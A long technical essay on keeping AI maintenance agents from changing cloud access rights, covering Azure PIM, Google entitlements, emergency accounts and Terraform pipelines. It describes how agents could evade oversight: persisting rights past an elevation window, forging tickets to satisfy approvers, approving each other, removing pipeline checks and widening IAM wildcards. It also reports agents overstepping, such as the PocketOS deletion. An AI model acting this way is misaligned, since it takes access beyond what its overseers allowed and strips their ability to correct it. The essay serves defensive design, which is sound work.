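Google's system also works by adding role bindings and later removing them, so a binding that an agent creates in the meantime would stay. An agent that can edit bindings could also alter the temporary one. Google warns that its system may not work as expected if anything else changes the bindings it manages, though the system can notify administrators of such changes.

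Other effects also outlast the window. If the agent removes an engineer's role at 02:20, the engineer is still locked out at 02:41. Microsoft notes that an application that caches role assignments may continue to allow access after PIM has removed the role. An agent may also still have information in its context that it no longer has the right to read. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) therefore proposes that the system treat a session as exposed to sensitive data until it clears the agent's entire context, even if the agent lost the right to read that data long before.

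Customers can avoid the worst of this by making agents eligible only for roles that cannot change access, such as Azure's Contributor role or a narrower one. If an agent has held a stronger role, a program outside its control should compare all access policies from before and after the agent held it. A person should review any difference that the approver did not ask for, including rights that people have lost.

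### Lending the right or taking the request

Temporary elevation gives the agent a right for a limited time, and the agent makes the change itself. Alternatively, the agent only requests a specific change, such as giving the `reports` application read access to one storage bucket, and a person or a separate service makes it. The agent's rights then stay the same.

Only the request-only design keeps the strict rule. Under the exact rule, an engineer's approval sets a new ceiling C. An agent with Owner for 30 minutes can give itself any right over the environment indefinitely, so the engineer would have to accept all of those rights as the ceiling. Owner also lets the agent remove people's roles, so under any ceiling, some reachable state would break the condition that people keep their rights. A shorter window makes no difference, since a program needs only seconds to create a role.

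If the agent can only file requests, the only thing it can change by itself is which requests are waiting. But whoever makes the requested change must actually decide whether to make it. A service that carried out every request would be equivalent to the nightly job in the on-call example. The agent must also be unable to alter a request after somebody has approved it.

A person can temporarily grant an agent a right without breaking the rule if the right does not involve managing access. For example, a person could grant an agent the right to restart a database, expiring after 20 minutes. The agent would have no way to keep that right longer, provided that it could not use the database to reach an identity with more privileges.

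In *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) describe a production system close to the request-only design. It manages network equipment in hundreds of data centres. More than 20 agents diagnose problems there, but they cannot write to the core platform or to devices. To make a repair, an agent hands it to a playbook, a fixed series of steps that people have written, reviewed and tested. Agents can get temporary elevation, for up to eight hours, only through playbooks. Some production changes require several people to approve a single operation, and agents cannot start that process.

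Over eight months the system recorded no unauthorised writes and blocked all 47 attempts at privilege escalation that it detected. Malik and colleagues also found that agents regularly tried to use tools outside their permitted set because they wrongly identified those tools as available. The system's own developers reported these figures, without a comparison group. "Unauthorised" means against the policy, so the count would miss any harmful change that the policy allowed. Still, the playbooks ran 1,474 times and the system wrongly refused only 0.3% of legitimate operations, which shows that agents can do useful work under this restriction.

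The agents have write access to some corporate and development systems. If these include the repository where teams keep their access policies, the required human review prevents an agent from changing its own limits.

### What the approver can see

At 02:10 the engineer on call has a role name, a list of resources, a duration and the agent's explanation. The explanation might read "Application cannot reach its storage, need Owner to repair". This is true but doesn't mention `deploy-repair`, which the agent had not yet thought of creating. The engineer is approving everything that Owner allows, although the explanation describes only one use.

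The explanation can also be wrong, as when the PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only a test environment. PIM does not check the explanation, and the justification in Microsoft's sample request is just the word "test". A customer can require a ticket number, but Microsoft calls that field information-only and does not compare it with any ticketing system.

Agents may also ask for more privilege than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a benchmark of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 language-model agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, although a less privileged one was enough. An approver who knows the system could suggest a smaller role. PIM has an option that lets the requester pick one, and Microsoft's Security Copilot, an AI assistant, can recommend one. But Copilot relies on the description in the request, so an error there could lead to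 a wrong recommendation.

Approvers make better decisions when they have information that the agent did not write. In another of Google's sample records, an approver turns down a request for storage rights because somebody has already resolved the issue, which the approver could not have learned from the request itself. For an access change, the most useful independent information is a list, produced by a separate program, of who would gain or lose which rights. The program can produce this list only if the request specifies the change. This is another advantage of the request-only design, since a request for 30 minutes of Owner does not specify what the agent would change.

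### Agents that approve one another

Blocking self-approval does not guarantee an independent review. Google's system checks that the requester and approver are different accounts, so one agent can approve another's request for a role even if the two share a model and instructions. If the requesting agent can obtain the approving agent's credentials, it can also approve its own request from that agent's account.

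Google's recommended use, in which an agent or service account checks for a valid ticket, has a similar weakness. Many maintenance agents can open tickets. Suppose the shop agent opens one that reads "Deployment blocked, Owner required" and then requests Owner with that ticket number. The approving program finds a real, open ticket that matches the request, but the requester created both. The check would be more reliable if only people could open or confirm such tickets.

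Requiring several approvals does not help if they all come from agents. Google lets customers require up to five approvals at each of two stages and counts each approver only once, so ten agents could satisfy the strictest setting without any person seeing the request. Customers that want automated checks can use agents at the first stage and reserve the second for people. An agent can then reject a bad request early but cannot grant one without a person's approval. The feature is in preview and requires one of the higher tiers of Google's security product.

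Malik and colleagues report a related limitation of their system, whose policies apply to each agent separately and do not fully deal with cases where one agent acts on another's output. An agent's approval is such an output, so a person should give the final approval for access changes. PIM comes closer to enforcing this than Google does.

### How carefully people approve

Many organisations already rely on people to stop agents. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals about agents that step outside their job. PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents* reports that 11% said they automatically block such an agent, 38% wait for a person to approve the action and 24% only log it. The other 27% gave some other answer. Respondents were describing their own practice, so actual practice could be worse.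 Logging alone is particularly weak for access changes, because the agent may have used its new rights before anybody reads the log.

More than three times as many respondents depend on approval as on automatic blocking, so it matters how carefully people decide. Parkinson and colleagues cite the best-known figure, a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. They argue that narrow permissions shift the burden onto users, who are likely to approve broad increases in authority to get on with their work.

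A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, though, because if most requests are sensible, a careful approver will also approve most of them. If users see 1,000 prompts, of which 20 would cause harm, and approve 930, the 70 they refuse could include all 20 harmful ones or none. The figure also comes from people working with a coding agent, who want it to finish, and may not apply to an engineer who approves another team's requests for administrator rights.

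To measure approval fatigue, researchers would have to plant requests known to be harmful and count how many of them people approve early and late in a shift. Neither the 93% figure nor the survey comes from such a test, so the evidence for fatigue among people who approve agents' requests is suggestive at best. There is still good reason to expect fatigue, because an agent can file requests all night and each one interrupts somebody. According to Microsoft, PIM also lets approvers decide on many requests at once. This saves time, but it makes it easy to approve a dangerous request along with twenty routine ones.

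### Fewer and more specific requests

Defenders of human approval can reply that these problems come from asking people too often and giving them too little information. On this view, approval works if requests are few, each is for a specific change, and someone other than the agent describes that change.

The more specific approval requests are, the more of them a person has to answer. An engineer who approves the Owner role for the night answers one request. If the agent has to ask separately about each role assignment, the engineer may have to answer a dozen, and may read the twelfth less carefully than the first. The number of these specific requests can fall only if something other than a person decides the routine cases.

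Malik and colleagues' playbooks do this by having people decide earlier. People reviewed about 60 playbooks, which then ran 1,474 times, or roughly 25 runs per review. A reviewer can study a fixed series of steps during the day, with colleagues, instead of judging an agent's explanation at two in the morning. Fixed rules also refused out-of-scope requests before any person had to consider them. This is the best available support for the reply, but it is indirect, because the study did not measure how well people judged requests or compare playbooks with approval of each action.

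Parkinson and colleagues propose to reduce requests by giving each agent a budget for elevated rights. More powerful rights use more of the budget. In their example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering, which includes changing who may do what, 9. A right also uses more of the budget as the agent comes closer to a forbidden combination, such as exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something. The multiplier is 1.5 when the agent has one of these three and 3 when it has two, and the system refuses the third however much budget remains. The agent can see how much of the budget each right would use and choose a way to do its task that uses less. If the budget runs out, the owner receives one combined request instead of many separate prompts.

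The paper presents this as a research agenda, and nobody has tested it yet. A combined request could also have the same problem as bulk approval. The fixed ceiling is the more useful part for a ban on access changes, because it can forbid a single kind of operation outright. An organisation could use it to forbid the agent from making any access changes. The agent would then never ask to make one itself, and people would see only its requests for someone else to do so.

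Present evidence gives an organisation more reason to rely on the restriction than on the approver. If an engineer carelessly approves a request for the `reports` application to read one bucket, the application gains only that right, whereas approving 30 minutes of Owner sets no such limit.

### When nobody can approve

In both PIM and Google's system, a request lapses if nobody answers within 24 hours. This is the safe default, but an agent that works at night may have to wait until morning. Malik and colleagues report a similar limitation. Their agents act under the authority of a person who must have an active session, so incidents after hours are harder to handle.

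Google suggests entitlements that give emergency responders access without waiting for approval, which makes sense for people on call. If the same entitlement lists an agent as a requester, the agent can get access without approval just by describing its problem as an emergency. The list of requesters should therefore name people individually or use a group that agents cannot join.

An approval system can also lock out the people who run it. In PIM, administrators can make all their powerful roles eligible instead of active, so that nobody has standing power. If they require approval but name no approvers, the active Global Administrators and Privileged Role Administrators become the default approvers. If none of them is active, nobody can approve the first activation, and the organisation loses control of its tenant without any agent's involvement. Microsoft advises naming at least two specific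 approvers for each role and keeping emergency accounts that do not depend on approval.

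## Emergency accounts that an agent cannot revoke

An emergency account is a human administrator account that an organisation keeps outside its normal controls for regaining access. Barring an agent from editing user accounts does not make one unnecessary, because people can lose access while their accounts stay intact. The main indirect causes are:

- **Sign-in policy.** Somebody adds a condition that people can't meet, such as a registered device.
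- **Group membership.** People often get their rights, or an exemption from a strict policy, through a group. Removing them from the group removes both.
- **Identity provider.** Many companies use federation, in which staff sign in to a cloud platform through a separate identity service. AWS's *SEC10-BP05 Pre-provision access* lists three ways to lose it: a compromised provider, a configuration mistake and an attack that overloads the system.
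- **Authentication method.** If every administrator confirms sign-ins by phone, a mobile network failure stops them all.
- **Organisation-wide deny.** A badly written service control policy (SCP) can forbid repairs in every member account.

Entra prevents anyone from deleting a tenant's last Global Administrator account. But Microsoft warns that if the company copies that account from a directory on its own servers, somebody can still delete or disable the original there. An agent that maintained those servers could do this even if it had no rights over Entra users.

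### Lockouts caused by a new sign-in policy

In *URGENT*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, an administrator (drau, 2026) describes how a Conditional Access policy in Entra shut down a ten-person company in March 2026. An attacker had stolen the administrator's session and sent phishing emails from the account. In response, a colleague created a policy that required all users to use multifactor authentication (a proof of identity in addition to the password). Nobody had registered a second factor yet, so the policy blocked everyone, including the administrators who could have turned it off.

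The administrator then used Claude Code and a stored application secret to try to create new users and reset passwords. This didn't restore access, probably because the policy covered new users too. Nine days after the post, a Microsoft moderator confirmed the cause and said the company's Data Protection team had helped restore access.

Two other posts describe similar lockouts. Darshan M (2026), in *Locked out due conditional access policy*, reported that a policy had blocked every Global Administrator and that the organisation had no emergency account. Microsoft reported a fix two weeks later. Beilhartz (2026), in *Locked out due to Conditional Access policy*, reported being unable to reach a person at Microsoft by phone after a rule requiring stronger authentication locked out all three Global Administrators.

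The people affected wrote these short accounts, and none of them blames an AI agent for the policy. An agent that could edit sign-in policies could make the same mistake, but it could then keep working while nobody could sign in to stop it, because a policy for users does not normally apply to an agent with its own identity.

Microsoft's Conditional Access optimization agent already works on these policies. It can create a new policy only in report-only mode, which records what the policy would have done but blocks nobody. It cannot change an existing policy until an administrator approves. Microsoft suggests protecting emergency accounts with a written instruction to the agent, for example to exclude the "Break Glass" group. This is a weak safeguard because the model may misapply the instruction, so the approving administrator should check that the policy itself contains the exclusion.

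### Microsoft's emergency accounts

Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts, each with a permanently active Global Administrator role, so that nobody has to activate the role in an emergency. The accounts should exist only in Entra, under the `onmicrosoft.com` domain that Microsoft provides, so that they do not depend on the company's own servers or identity provider.

Microsoft recommends that emergency accounts sign in with a passkey on a hardware key, or with a certificate if the customer already issues certificates. The method should differ from the one other administrators use, so that a single failure doesn't lock out every administrator. Either method satisfies Microsoft's requirement for multifactor authentication. The customer excludes the accounts from every Conditional Access policy that blocks or restricts sign-in, usually by putting them in a dedicated group and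 excluding the group.

An agent that manages security groups could remove an emergency account from that group, perhaps while cleaning up groups that seem unused. The removal would have no effect until the next emergency, when an ordinary policy would block the account.

Customers can address this by putting the accounts and the group in an Entra restricted management administrative unit. Only administrators assigned to that unit can then change them. Microsoft states that applications cannot change them by default, even with Graph permissions that would normally allow it. A Global Administrator can still become one of the unit's administrators, which leaves a record in the audit log, but Entra does not let agents hold the Global Administrator role.

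The unit protects users, devices and groups but not the sign-in policies. An agent that can edit a policy can remove the exclusion from it without changing the group, so the customer should withhold the right to edit policies. The customer can also make changing or deleting a sign-in policy a protected action, which requires extra authentication from the user. This helps most where an agent works in an engineer's session, since a person would have to supply the hardware key. Microsoft advises excluding an emergency account from this requirement too.

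Regaining access does not undo the damage. Entra keeps deleted users and many other objects for 30 days, but Entra Diff's *Recoverability Overview* (2026), which tracks edits to Microsoft's documentation, shows that a misconfigured object changes in place and never reaches the recycle bin, so administrators need an earlier copy. Entra's backup feature can supply one if somebody can sign in to use it. According to Microsoft Tech Community, the feature can restore all Conditional Access policies or just selected objects.

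### The AWS management account and Google super administrators

AWS's *Break glass access* places emergency access in the organisation's management account. It recommends at least two users there, each with their own password and hardware key, although AWS otherwise discourages such users. Often one trusted person holds the password and another the key. In an emergency, the users take on a special role that the organisation has set up in every member account.

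SCPs do not apply in the management account, so an organisation-wide deny cannot stop these users from signing in. But it can block the special roles in the member accounts unless each SCP exempts them. If somebody forgets the exemption, an emergency user with administrator rights can still correct the SCP from the management account.

AWS also has a simpler fallback that lets staff sign in to AWS directly from their identity provider if IAM Identity Center, its central sign-in service, fails. AWS notes that this works only if the provider is available and the customer has prepared the roles beforehand. In the first step of AWS's *Emergency failover process*, the provider's administrator must also switch the connection on. The fallback therefore does not help if an agent has broken the identity provider.

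The AWS root user is the last resort for emergency access. Someone who loses its password can reset it through the registered email inbox, and can also use the registered phone number to prove ownership. AWS recommends that separate groups control the inbox and the phone, because one person with both could take over the account. Organisations can remove root credentials from member accounts, which leaves fewer credentials to steal but makes the management account more important.

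AWS's pages conflict on whether access can be recovered when hardware keys are lost. AWS describes recovering access by email and phone after every device is lost, but *SEC01-BP02 Secure account root user and properties* warns that enrolling more than one device turns off recovery for a lost device. It is safer to assume that recovery will not work, so the organisation should keep spare keys in separate places.

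On Google Cloud, the equivalent is a super administrator, an account in Google's identity service that can appoint the cloud's Organization Administrators. *Super administrator account best practices* recommends keeping super administrators out of the group that does daily administration. For emergencies, Google Cloud advises creating two to five accounts that do not use the company's single sign-on, each with at least two hardware keys. At least one should be exempt from policies that restrict access by device or location.

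Google also advises against automatic password rotation for these accounts. A program that rotates a super administrator's password needs super administrator privileges, which makes it attractive to attackers. The advice applies to agents too, since an agent that could rotate an emergency password could also lock people out by failing to save the new one.

### When recovery tools fail with the system

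Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 involved no AI. Facebook (2021) reported the next day that a command issued during routine maintenance to assess the capacity of its backbone, the network linking its data centres, had instead disconnected all of them. A bug had kept an audit tool from stopping the command. Facebook's DNS servers, which tell other computers where to find its sites, could no longer reach the data centres and automatically withdrew from the internet.

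Engineers couldn't reach the data centres over the normal network, and the separate emergency network was down too. The loss of DNS also disabled many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. They had to go to the buildings, where strict physical security and tamper-resistant hardware slowed them further. Fox Business' *Facebook employees' badges not allowing them in buildings amid outage* relayed reports that some staff badges no longer opened doors. The outage began at about 11:39 a.m. Eastern Time and ended that evening, according to Communications of the ACM.

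Nobody had revoked any engineer's rights, so a check of access policies would have found nothing wrong. Facebook regularly rehearsed the loss of a service, a data centre or a whole region, but had never simulated the loss of the backbone, which its main recovery tools relied on.

Cloud customers can have the same problem when a system they don't control fails. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage in October 2025 that began with an empty DNS record in the Northern Virginia region. For about an hour and a half, users with AWS passwords and customers whose Identity Center was in that region had trouble signing in. Root users and some federated users got errors in other regions, so a company with all four ways to sign in could have had trouble with every one. Customers also couldn't open support cases for nearly three hours.

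### A dependency table for the shop

An organisation can look for such connections by listing everything each recovery path relies on. A path counts as independent only if the agent cannot change anything the path relies on, directly or through another program.

Suppose the shop runs on AWS and its staff sign in through Entra. The maintenance agent cannot edit user accounts, sign-in policies or human roles, but it manages ordinary Entra security groups and the DNS records for the shop's domain.

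| Recovery path | What it relies on | What the agent can alter | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sign-in to AWS | Entra, its sign-in policies, a group that grants access, Identity Center | The group | No |
| Direct sign-in from Entra when Identity Center fails | Entra, its sign-in policies, an emergency group, an Entra administrator, prepared AWS roles | The emergency group | No |
| Entra emergency account | Microsoft's domain, a hardware key in a safe, a group that exempts it from sign-in policies | The exemption group | No |
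| AWS emergency user | The management account, a password and a hardware key held by two people | Nothing | Yes |
| AWS root user with stored credentials | The management account, a password and a hardware key in separate safes | Nothing | Yes |
| AWS root user after losing the password | The registered inbox and phone number | The inbox, because DNS records decide where the domain's email goes | No |

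The agent can interfere with four of the six paths without touching a user account. Both independent paths lead into AWS, so neither would help repair Entra. The shop can fix this by moving the exemption group into a restricted management unit. It can also register the root user's email address at a domain whose DNS the agent does not control. The first two paths would still depend on the agent, which is acceptable for everyday access as long as people have an independent way into both systems.

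The table includes indirect control. If a pipeline sets DNS records or group members from a file that the agent can edit, the agent can change them, sometimes just by leaving out a line. The shop needs to review the table whenever the agent gains a right or a recovery path changes. The table covers only what the agent can control, so it doesn't show that an AWS outage could affect all the AWS paths at once.

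### The cost of an exempt account

Every exemption that keeps an emergency account working also removes an obstacle for an attacker who steals access to it. Someone with an Entra emergency account can control the whole tenant, and someone with administrator access to an AWS management account can reach every account in the organisation. Theft is a real risk, since the ten-person company's lockout began with a stolen administrator session.

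Emergency accounts are easier to protect than ordinary administrator accounts because people rarely use them. Their keys can stay in a safe, and any sign-in outside a drill should trigger an alarm, which would be impractical for accounts that people use all day. For most organisations, keeping two well-guarded accounts is less risky than waiting a week or more for a provider to restore access.

The credentials should be stored where no agent can read them. The PocketOS agent used a token it had found in a file, and an emergency password in a similar file would have given it far more power. Google Cloud recommends storing the credentials physically rather than in a software password manager, with copies in several offices and the password kept apart from the key. AWS warns against storing the root password in a tool that needs the same account to run, because anyone who forgot the password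 would lose access to the tool as well.

Splitting the password and key between two people applies separation of duties to the emergency account, but both people must be reachable, even at night. Microsoft also allows individual emergency accounts, which make it clearer who acted and let administrators work remotely. Facebook's engineers accepted a similar tradeoff after its outage, concluding that better daily security was worth slower recovery from a rare failure.

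Sign-in alerts for emergency accounts also need protection from the agent. In Microsoft's example, an Azure Monitor rule notifies other administrators whenever an emergency account signs in. That rule is an Azure resource, so an agent with broad rights over infrastructure might be able to delete it. The organisation should keep the rule and its logs in a part of Azure where the agent has no rights.

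Microsoft recommends a drill at least every 90 days and after changes in IT staff. Authorised people sign in, carry out an administrative task and confirm that the alarm goes off. They also check who may use the accounts and whether the written procedure is current. The best time for an extra drill is just before a risky change to access. AWS describes a migration of access to Kubernetes clusters that caused no lockouts, which it attributes to the team having confirmed that the emergency path worked in every account before starting.

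## Terraform: how an edited file changes access rights

An agent kept away from accounts, policies and recovery paths can still change access if it can edit the files that define them. Many organisations use infrastructure as code, which means describing servers, networks and access rights in text files that software uses to set them up. The most common tool is HashiCorp's Terraform. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) draws on 349,975 proposed infrastructure changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, and 291,804 of them involved Terraform.

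An agent that edits such files needs no IAM rights of its own to change access, because a more powerful identity applies its edits, as the nightly job did with the on-call list.

### From file to access right

Suppose the shop keeps its Terraform files in a repository, a store that records every version of each file. The agent may edit the files and propose changes, but it has no AWS role and cannot call AWS. Someone asks the agent to let the basket application show pictures from a new storage bucket.

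The agent edits the file that describes the basket application's role and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the edit into the main version of the files. This starts a pipeline of automatic steps, which first runs Terraform in planning mode. Terraform compares the proposed files with its state file (a record of what it manages) and with what currently exists on AWS, then lists everything it would create, change or delete. An engineer reads and approves the edit and the list, then merges the pull request. The pipeline then takes on its deployment role, the identity it uses to apply infrastructure code, and Terraform makes the changes.

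| Stage | Who acts | Identity that AWS checks | Basket application's rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit and pull request | Agent | None | Unchanged |
| Plan | Pipeline | A planning role or the deployment role | Unchanged |
| Approve and merge | Engineer | None | Unchanged |
| Apply | Pipeline | Deployment role | Changed |

At the last stage, AWS checks whether the deployment role may rewrite the basket role's policy. It may, so AWS makes the change and logs it under the deployment role's name. The agent's text has become policy under another principal's authority. A permissions boundary on the agent's own role would not have stopped this, and neither would an SCP for principals tagged as agents, because the agent sent AWS no request for them to block. What the agent can do depends on three other things:

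changes the agent can cause = (changes it can write in the repository) ∩ (changes the pipeline lets through) ∩ (changes the deployment role may make)

The deployment role usually has broad permissions because it must be able to create anything the files describe. If they describe roles and policies, it can change access. An organisation can limit this power by using two deployment roles, one for servers and applications and one for access rights. The second serves only a separate repository that the agent cannot edit. The drawback is that an application that needs new access requires two pull requests. Whether there is one deployment role or two, each role's own policy should be kept out of files the agent can edit, because a merged edit could expand that role's permissions.

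Malik and colleagues' playbooks also act with rights that the agents lack, but people wrote and tested each playbook beforehand. A Terraform pipeline carries out whatever the merged files describe, and here the agent writes the files, so the human decision has to come at the approval stage. Under the exact rule, an engineer who approves the edit knowing that it will open the new bucket to the basket application sets a new ceiling. The edit is a self-grant only if nobody made that decision.

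The approval also has to cover the change Terraform makes. Terraform can save a plan and later apply exactly that plan. If the pipeline instead makes a new plan after the approval, it may apply something the engineer never saw, for example because somebody merged another edit in between.

### An application change that widens a role

Before the edit, the basket application's role can read pictures from one bucket:

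```hcl
resource "aws_iam_role_policy" "basket_images" {
  name = "read-images"
  role = "shop-basket"

  policy = jsonencode({
    Version = "2012-10-17"
    Statement = [{
      Effect   = "Allow"
      Action   = "s3:GetObject"
      Resource = "arn:aws:s3:::shop-images/*"
    }]
  })
}
```

The new pictures are in a bucket called `shop-images-2026`. The agent changes one line:

```hcl
      Resource = "arn:aws:s3:::shop-*/*"
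```

An asterisk stands for any text, so the new pattern covers both picture buckets. It also covers `shop-customer-exports` and any future bucket whose name starts with `shop-`. The pictures appear in the basket, and the application's tests all pass.

An engineer who thinks this request is only about pictures may well approve it. The basket application can then read exported customer records, although nobody decided that it should. The agent can reach those records too, because it writes the application's code, which the same pipeline deploys. Listing the two picture buckets by name would have given the application access to the pictures without opening the other buckets.

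*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) describes this kind of error as a risk when language models write policies. A model asked for access to buckets for logs and backups might allow access to every bucket with "log" or "backup" in its name.

A wildcard is most dangerous when the action it applies to manages access. Datadog's *Role with privilege escalation by actions iam attachrolepolicy* warns about Terraform code that lets a role attach policies to every role in the account. A program with that role could attach an administrator policy to its own role. If a reviewer approved one such statement, the program could grant access from then on without a pull request.

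### People missing from a complete list

Suppose the shop also runs servers in a Google Cloud project. Two engineers, Amira and Ben, can start and stop the servers. An administrator gave them that role by hand in Google's web console, so the Terraform files do not mention it. The agent has to give the same role to a new program that restarts hung servers. Before the edit, the file only creates an account for the program:

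```hcl
resource "google_service_account" "restart_job" {
  project    = "shop-prod"
  account_id = "restart-job"
}
```

The agent leaves that block alone and adds another:

```hcl
resource "google_project_iam_binding" "restart_job" {
  project = "shop-prod"
  role    = "roles/compute.instanceAdmin.v1"
  members = [
    "serviceAccount:${google_service_account.restart_job.email}"
  ]
}
```

The edit is meant to add one grant, and it names no person. But Terraform treats the `members` list in this kind of block as complete, so applying the edit makes the program the only holder of the role in the project.

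| | Has the role before | Has the role after |
|---|---|---|
| Amira | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No |
| Restart program | No | Yes |

The engineers can no longer stop the servers unless another role, such as one on the whole organisation, gives them that right. The plan does not show this loss of access. Terraform has no record of the grants that the administrator made by hand, so the plan's summary reads "1 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy", and a reviewer who looks for deletions will find none.

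If the agent had used `google_project_iam_member`, which takes a single member instead of a list, Terraform would have added the program without removing the engineers. Terraform calls each such block a resource, and both clouds have additive resources, which manage one grant and leave the rest unchanged, and authoritative resources, which replace every grant within their scope. Google Cloud's *Working with resources* describes authoritative resources as the "only source of truth" for the permissions they cover.

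| Terraform resource | What it manages | Grants that the file leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| `google_project_iam_member` | One member's hold on one role | Stay |
| `google_project_iam_binding` | Everyone who has one role in a project | Terraform removes them for that role |
| `google_project_iam_policy` | All access set on a project | Terraform removes them all |
| `aws_iam_role_policy_attachment` | One policy on one role | Stay |
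| `aws_iam_policy_attachment` | Everyone in an account who has one policy | Terraform removes them for that policy |

Google's documentation for the whole-project resource warns: "You can accidentally lock yourself out of your project using this resource." Deleting the resource "removes access from anyone without organization-level access to the project", so an agent could lock people out by deleting a block that looked redundant. Pulumi's *PolicyAttachment* (2026), the documentation of a similar tool, similarly warns that AWS users, roles and groups that got a policy in any other way "will have that attached policy revoked by this resource".

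Some removals appear in a plan as additions. Google documents a resource called `google_project_iam_member_remove`, which removes a role from a named member when Terraform creates the resource.

Authoritative resources do have the advantage of removing grants that somebody made outside Terraform, including any that an agent made for itself. HashiCorp's *Exclusive relationship management resources* notes that users often cite the loss of this kind of control as a reason not to switch to separate resources for each grant. An organisation can keep the advantage by putting authoritative resources in a repository that the agent cannot edit.

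The same property can make a lockout return after a repair. If somebody uses an emergency account to restore Amira's role by hand, the pipeline will remove the role again the next time it applies the files. Whoever makes the repair also has to correct the file or stop the pipeline.

Two files can also conflict even when each looks correct on its own. Pulumi warns that Google's binding and member resources work together only if they do not grant the same role. In *Managing IAM permissions across multiple Workspaces in TFE*, a discussion on HashiCorp's forum, a user had several Terraform configurations changing access to one project. The user's solution was to stop using the whole-project resource. An agent that sees only one configuration cannot tell that another depends on a grant the agent is about to replace.

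People make these mistakes too. kayman-mk (2024), a contributor to a program that checks Terraform code for known problems, added a warning about the authoritative AWS resource because of "common misuse". The warning is off by default, so a team has to know about the danger to turn it on.

### Where the pipeline's assumptions fail

Planning on an unreviewed pull request can be unsafe because Terraform runs code while it plans, even though the plan itself doesn't change the cloud platform. Terraform starts plugins that communicate with AWS or Google Cloud, and the configuration files can name other programs for it to run. If the pipeline plans with the deployment role, unreviewed code can use all of that role's rights, and approving the change later gives no protection. Planning should therefore have its own read-only role. Even that role needs care, because state files often contain passwords.

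*GHAgentCI* (2026), a dataset of automated GitHub workflows that run coding agents, gives some idea of how often projects leave a similar opening. It includes 327 workflows with a type of trigger that can expose a repository's secrets to pull requests from outsiders, and only 55% of these restrict who can trigger them. The workflows do not necessarily run Terraform, so the figure does not measure how common this weakness is.

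**The organisation decides which checks run.** The pipeline's steps are written in a file, often in the same repository as the infrastructure code. An agent trying to fix a failed deployment might remove the check that failed, or let Terraform apply changes without waiting for approval. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) cites a study by Ghaleb in which agents' edits to pipeline files were uncommon. Even so, one such edit can affect every later change, so the organisation has to protect these files separately.

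The pipeline can also have more access than its steps need. In *GHAgentCI*, only 19% of the workflows triggered by a new issue or comment declare what their access token may do. The rest rely on a default, which someone may have set years earlier for a different purpose.

A project's access rights can depend on code outside the repository under review. A module is a package of Terraform code that several projects can reuse. If a project always takes the newest version of a module, anyone who edits the module can change the project's access rights without touching the project's files. Fixing the module to an exact version prevents surprise changes, but when the project later upgrades, the pull request may show only a new version number, while the new access policy is in a different repository. Pipelines have the same problem with the ready-made components they load. In one group of *GHAgentCI*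 workflows, only 24% of the components that vendors provide for running agents were fixed to an exact version.

Many teams let bots update the versions of the software they depend on, and merge the updates without review if the tests pass. Barrak and colleagues found that 88.2% of bots' pull requests were upgrades and only 0.2% broadened permissions. About 10% or more of AI agents' pull requests broadened permissions, so a merging rule that worked for bots is unsafe for agents, even if their pull requests pass the same tests. The 0.2% may be too low, because a grant inside an upgraded module would probably not have appeared in the text the researchers analysed.

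With automatic merging, no person makes a decision between the agent's edit and the new policy, so under the exact rule, every access change that gets through is the agent's own action. There may also be little time to catch a mistake after the merge. In Malik and colleagues' system, a merged access policy takes effect within 30 seconds.

**Review protects access rights only if the reviewer notices an access change and understands it.** The dangerous change in the basket example was a single line, which could be easy to miss in a long pull request. In Barrak and colleagues' data, the median pull request changed 71 lines when it came from a person and 247 or 302 when it came from an agent, depending on whether it disclosed the agent's involvement.

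Vatsa and colleagues tested how well 41 graduate students and software engineers, who reported moderate experience with AWS, could read access policies. In one task, they read a policy in which several narrow statements surrounded a broad one that opened every storage bucket. Only 25 of the 41 correctly described everything the policy allowed. In another task, they compared two versions of a policy that looked different but had the same effect. Only 18 recognised that the new version added no access, and 16 that it removed none. A program that summarised what each policy allowed raised all of these scores.

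The comparison task measured false alarms, which waste a reviewer's time but do not let anything dangerous through. The participants' failure to describe the broad policy is more worrying. They knew they were looking for access problems and had little else to read, so an engineer reviewing 300 lines of routine changes may well do worse. But an administrator who works with these policies every day may do better.

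### How often AI-written code widens access

Researchers have counted how often agents' infrastructure code broadens permissions and tested how accurately models write policies. Neither kind of study shows how often agents' code grants more access than an application needs.

Barrak and colleagues made the largest count, classifying 349,156 pull requests opened in 49,241 repositories between January 2025 and May 2026. They distinguished disclosed agents, which open a pull request under their own account or sign it, from silent agents, which leave traces only in the individual edits. Two language models then labelled what 231,151 of the pull requests did, and the researchers corrected the estimates using samples checked by hand.

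By these estimates, 14.2% of silent agents' pull requests broadened permissions, compared with 9.5% for disclosed agents and 9.8% for people. The data do not establish that either kind of agent broadens permissions at a different rate than people do. The rate was highest, at 24.1%, for agents' pull requests that added resources to an existing module. Many of these grants were presumably necessary, since a new component often needs access to something. The figures therefore measure how often a reviewer has an access decision to make, not how often an agent requested more access than it needed.

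In the study, silent agents' pull requests outnumbered those of disclosed agents by 2.6 to 1, so a separation-of-duties rule that applies only to agent accounts would miss most agent-written changes. Reviewers don't seem much stricter with agents than with people about access changes. Within the same repository, silent agents' pull requests that broadened permissions were merged about as often as people's, and the estimated difference of 1.6 percentage points could be due to chance. All the repositories were on GitHub, and practice inside large companies may differ.

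Tests of how well models write policies are less reassuring, though they used older models. Vatsa and colleagues had models explain 587 AWS policies in words, then rebuild each policy from its explanation. Depending on the model, the rebuilt policy allowed exactly the same requests as the original in 15.4% to 93.7% of cases. The models designed for step-by-step reasoning also had to predict whether a policy would allow particular requests. They were right 59.1% to 67.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

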